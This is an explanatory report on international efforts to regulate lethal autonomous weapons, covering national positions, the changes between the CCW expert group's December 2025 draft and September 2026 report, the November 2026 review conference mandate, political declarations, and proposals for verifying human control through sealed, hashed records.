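China has said it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper, it listed the features of unacceptable weapons, including no human involvement at any stage of a mission and no way to stop the weapon once activated. A weapon with a working abort switch would apparently fall outside the definition, even if nobody could use the switch in time. China has not published a detailed counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't compare this position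 with what it requires of its own forces.

Israel holds that existing humanitarian law is enough and that people should exercise judgment over the use of force. Accounts of targeting in Gaza suggest that its military's written requirement to examine each target may have little effect unless commanders provide the staff and time to follow it.

Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces in June 2024, the first military branch of its kind, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Its officials generally say that people should decide whether to strike, while its engineers automate more of the flight. Ukrainian units change their drones and software so often that they would find it hard to copy a process requiring two rounds of approval by three senior officials. They could more easily adopt a standard rule for every new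 version, such as making the drone abandon its attack if it loses the object its operator marked.

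## What have states agreed, and could anyone check that they comply?

Directive 3000.09 and other national policies bind only the governments that write them. Since 2014, governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons under the CCW, a 1980 framework treaty whose protocols restrict land mines, blinding lasers and a few other weapons. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

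One reason the major military powers take part in the talks is that no majority can outvote them, but the same rule limits what the talks can produce. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, Human Rights Watch reports, and 70 of them were parties to the convention. Those 70 states make up 55% of the parties, which would be enough in a body that decided by simple majority.

### What changed between December and September

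From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days in formal meetings on a "set of elements of an instrument". The phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group had provisionally agreed on every clause in the December 2025 version of the draft kept by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was. It adopted its report on 4 September 2026. By then it was actually early on the 5th, but the chair had proposed that evening that they "stop the clock" because the text was unfinished, according to a United Nations transcript.

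| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology | A "combination" of them "operating together" |
| People's role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", in the US delegate's words |
| Making or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Removed |
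| Ethical considerations | States should ensure "due regard" for them | Removed |
| A weapon changing its own mission | No significant change without a person | Absent, according to France |
| Legal review after a modification | Required if the change significantly affects targeting | Absent, according to France |

The change of word order in the second row may matter because, if "human" applies only to "judgment", a government could argue that a timer or a software monitor provides the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates in the final week to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

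In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained one of the deletions, the clause on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and changing it to "should" risked weakening duties that states already had, so he removed the clause. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

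Other cuts came on the last day, when the United States and Russia spent nearly 15 hours revising the text in private, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed a requirement that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and another that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch says explainability and traceability were also removed. None of these four qualities appears in the December draft, so states must have added them during 2026 and then dropped them.

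The loss of "predictable" may do limited harm. The December draft also banned using a weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, and France says the final report contains clear prohibitions. No similar provision makes up for the loss of traceability, which would have given investigators some basis for demanding the logs they need to reconstruct an attack.

It is less clear what happened to the limits set in advance. The December draft said that states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out on its own. It gave no figures, so a government could have set limits as loose as a week and an entire sea. It also called for timely deactivation or a mechanism such as self-destruction. Human Rights Watch does not list either measure among the final cuts, and Italy said the report still had measures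 to put human control into effect. But Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice. Some of these measures probably survived in a weaker form.

### How much control the text requires

Shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under Türkiye's interpretation, a weapon may act by itself within mission parameters that a person has authorised.

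No other reading would work for a ship's gun, because nobody can directly control each shot at a supersonic missile. Türkiye is not alone in this view, since Italy also described the required control as direct or indirect. But the same reading would cover a munition that searches a town for an hour within parameters a person approved that morning. The law on distinction and precautions would still apply to that munition, but the words "control and human judgment" would add very little to that law.

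The report's description of an autonomous weapon is broader. It covers any combination that can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" when its operator does not intervene. Before adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding that these words refer to what a weapon can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. A weapon falls outside the description if people choose a specific group of targets, such as one formation they have identified, but inside it if they choose only a category and the weapon finds the members. Directive 3000.09 draws nearly the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

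EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary by the lawyer Aurel Sari, calls the description a mixed success. The earlier wording, "functionally integrated", limited the description to parts that a weapon needs in order to work. It excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording covers parts that operate together, which can form a much looser network where one sensor finds the target today and another tomorrow. Sari points out that nobody can then say in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon, or which of it needs a legal review. The chair told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old.

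The final wording still excludes software that only proposes targets, because it covers only weapons that can attack without intervention. SIPRI made the same point about an earlier draft. An analyst who approves a house as a target after ten seconds has intervened, however briefly. The talks have therefore concentrated on weapons that may leave no time for a person to intervene, and have largely left out planned strikes, where commanders could allow that time.

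### Would any of these texts forbid a weapon that reacts in milliseconds?

Neither the December draft nor the September report would forbid a defensive weapon for being fast. Phalanx does fall within the description, because the chair reads it as depending on what a weapon can do. Phalanx normally destroys missiles, which kills nobody, but it can also shoot down a crewed jet.

The description only determines which weapons the rules apply to. The December draft prohibited using weapons that by their nature can't comply with IHL, using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and attacking civilians. None of these prohibitions mentions reaction time. Using a gun to fire at missiles over open water would violate none of them. Using a tank's protection system in a crowded street might violate the second, but the reason would be the people standing beside the tank rather than the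 system's speed.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules that would still allow such weapons. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict. The rest could target only objects that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles, with limits on time, area and scale. The ICRC says the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons" (ICRC, 2026). It has also asked for supervision that lets a person intervene in time, but nobody can do that for a single shot at a grenade 0.4 seconds away. A treaty on these lines would have to allow for the crew intervening only between shots, by switching the system off.

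The deleted clause on reviewing targets is the most likely to have caused trouble. If it required someone to check each target before the weapon fires, it would have ruled out automatic mode on a ship. But if an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, as Boulanin and colleagues argue, the crew could have complied by reviewing the class of target beforehand. States could also have limited the clause to attacks planned in advance, where a review would take commanders some time but would not expose a crew to a missile.

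### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the other parties at a preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. It saw no convincing argument for additional limits and said that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It accepted that people must control them but wanted each state to choose how. The US delegate wanted experts to spend more years on how existing rules apply, and states to describe their own practice voluntarily. At the conference itself, the United States favoured non-binding norms, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

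Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The ICRC also argues that clear rules would spare manufacturers costly redesigns later. In August, the ICRC and the UN renewed a call for bans and restrictions, as the Associated Press reported in *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target and kill humans* (2026).

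Russia is right that an indiscriminate attack is already illegal, whether a person or software chose the target. But states such as Austria and the United States disagree about whether existing law requires human control. A treaty could settle that question, which Russia's approach would leave open.

A treaty would help only if its wording were more precise than the law it supplements. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" would not narrow the disagreement between Austrian and American officials. A ban on targeting people would be much clearer, as would a limit on how long a weapon can search for targets. The December draft, on which states had reached provisional consensus, contained neither.

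### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the report. Løvold (2026) describes how the mandate shrank over the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate".

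On Friday afternoon the draft text on the screen referred to a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, since the convention is already a framework with protocols attached. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about 2 am the wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 am both phrases had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

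Jurist reports that the expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide at the end whether the result is binding. The presiding Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to one.

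Russia and the United States got a process in which either can veto binding rules, as Løvold concludes, but they would have kept that veto under the version with "negotiate", which also included the words "by consensus". The parties gave themselves a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2007 and failed to agree on a protocol in 2011. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" seems more serious than the loss of "negotiate", because those were the only words that described what the instrument should contain.

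Løvold says that governments serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments have done so before. Many states thought the CCW's 1996 rules on land mines were too weak, and within two years Canada and others had produced a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, but the UN General Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. China abstained from that vote but joined the treaty in 2020.

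South Africa, South Korea and India warned against splitting the talks between forums. If the states that build most autonomous weapons stayed out of a new treaty, it would at first bind mainly states that have few of them. It might still discourage exports and give smaller armed forces a common standard. It seems unlikely to restrain Russia or the United States, since neither has joined the mine ban.

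### Votes, declarations and summits

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. The first resolution passed by 152 votes to four, and the 2024 one by 166 to three, according to CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups. Russia voted against both. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports. These resolutions show how much support regulation has, but they aren't legally binding.

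The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but not Russia or China. Signatories promise legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers military AI in general, so it includes decision-support software that the CCW texts leave out. It has no legal force and no procedure for checking whether states keep their promises.

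Support has fallen for the documents issued at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, signed the second, the "Blueprint for Action", in Seoul in 2024. The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, according to SIPRI. Only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed its document, "Pathways to Action", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, and neither the United States nor China was among them. This document was meant to turn the earlier principles into practical steps, which may partly explain why fewer governments signed it.

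### What an inspector could see

If states agreed to ban attacks without a person's approval, an inspector could board a destroyer, photograph its Phalanx gun and count the rounds. The inspector still couldn't tell whether the crew would use the gun in manual or automatic mode the next day, because the gun is the same in both. Under the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles, inspectors could check compliance by counting launchers and measuring missiles, because banned missiles differed physically from permitted ones.

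On a drone, even the switch between modes may not be visible to an inspector. One version of the software follows a truck that an operator has marked, and another searches for trucks by itself, but both use the same camera, processor and motors. A technician could install the permitted version before an inspection and switch to the other afterwards, each time within minutes.

Parts found in wreckage give some clues. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer built for running neural networks, in a Russian V2U attack drone. The drone could have used it to recognise targets by itself, but the same computer can help a drone navigate without satellites, so its presence doesn't show who chose the target on a particular flight.

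Inspectors would learn more from reading the software, but governments are unlikely to allow it. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. An inspector who got the code would still have to confirm that it was the version in use, and would find it hard to predict from a neural network's parameters what the weapon would attack.

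The December draft left enforcement to each state. Governments would investigate their own incidents through "effective internal mechanisms", with no international inspectors. The chair later shortened a paragraph on states' duties so that it would not interfere in internal matters.

### Sealed records of human control

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that inspectors look for evidence that a person had made each decision, instead of checking that weapons lack a capability. They made the proposal in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

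For every use of force, a state would record what the operator saw, what the operator did and who was responsible. It would keep the recording secret and send a treaty organisation only a short code computed from it, called a cryptographic hash. Changing one pixel would produce a completely different code, and nobody could reconstruct the recording from the code. If another state later questioned an attack, inspectors could ask for the recording, compute its code and compare it with the one the state had sent. A match would show that nobody had altered the recording since the state sent the code.

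Inspectors could also pick recordings at random. A state attacking about 430 targets a day, the average rate of the US campaign against Iran, would send in about 13,000 codes a month. If 1% of the attacks had broken the rule, a random sample of 300 recordings would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. One inspector would need 150 hours to review the sample, at half an hour per recording.

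The codes would reveal how many attacks a state had carried out. The state could hide the number by combining each day's codes into one, but inspectors could then no longer be sure they were sampling from the full set.

A hash shows only that a recording hasn't changed since the state sealed it. A state could fake a recording before sealing it, and software can now produce convincing video in the time available. A short deadline for sending the hash would make this harder, as would cameras that digitally sign their own footage. A state could also leave out an attack. Inspectors would then need outside evidence, such as a crater with no hash for that place and time. But in a war between two large drone forces, there may be thousands of craters that either side could have made.

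A genuine recording might still show an analyst approving a house as a target after ten seconds. That would satisfy a rule requiring approval, but the recording would also show inspectors how little checking had taken place, which they can't learn in any other way. A recording from a ship's gun in automatic mode would contain no approvals of individual shots, so states would have to agree that it should show who switched on that mode, when, and within what limits.

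### Mines and poison gas

The 1997 mine ban treaty has no standing inspectorate. Its parties report each year on their stocks and clearance, and they have never used their power to send a fact-finding mission to a state suspected of breaking the rules. They have nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and campaigners publish an annual survey of who is still laying them. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving the treaty because they felt threatened by Russia, which borders all five.

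Chemical weapons have a similar history. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but provided for no inspections. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s. The main armies in Europe refrained from using chemical weapons during the Second World War, partly because they feared retaliation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, added inspectors, who have verified the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes that states declared. Syria joined in 2013 but kept an undeclared capability, and the treaty's investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

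These examples show that states often keep to a ban that is hard to enforce, at least while the weapon isn't very useful to them or they fear that an enemy will retaliate with the same weapon. They also show the value of physical evidence. Mines stay in the ground and sarin leaves traces in soil and blood, but a missile leaves the same crater whether a person or software chose the target. Autonomous weapons are becoming more useful as jamming improves, so governments have a growing incentive to cheat and a good chance of not being caught.

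Rules about where and when a weapon may attack would be easier to check than rules about who decides, because witnesses, satellites and wreckage can establish the place and time of an attack without access to software. Commanders won't want to publish their limits beforehand, but Gubrud and Altmann's method could apply here. Before activating a weapon, a commander would seal a file stating its area, duration and permitted targets, and submit the file's hash. After a disputed attack, the state would open the file. An attack 5 km outside the area or an hour after the deadline would be evidence of a breach or a malfunction, though an attack inside the limits would not show whether anyone had set them with care.
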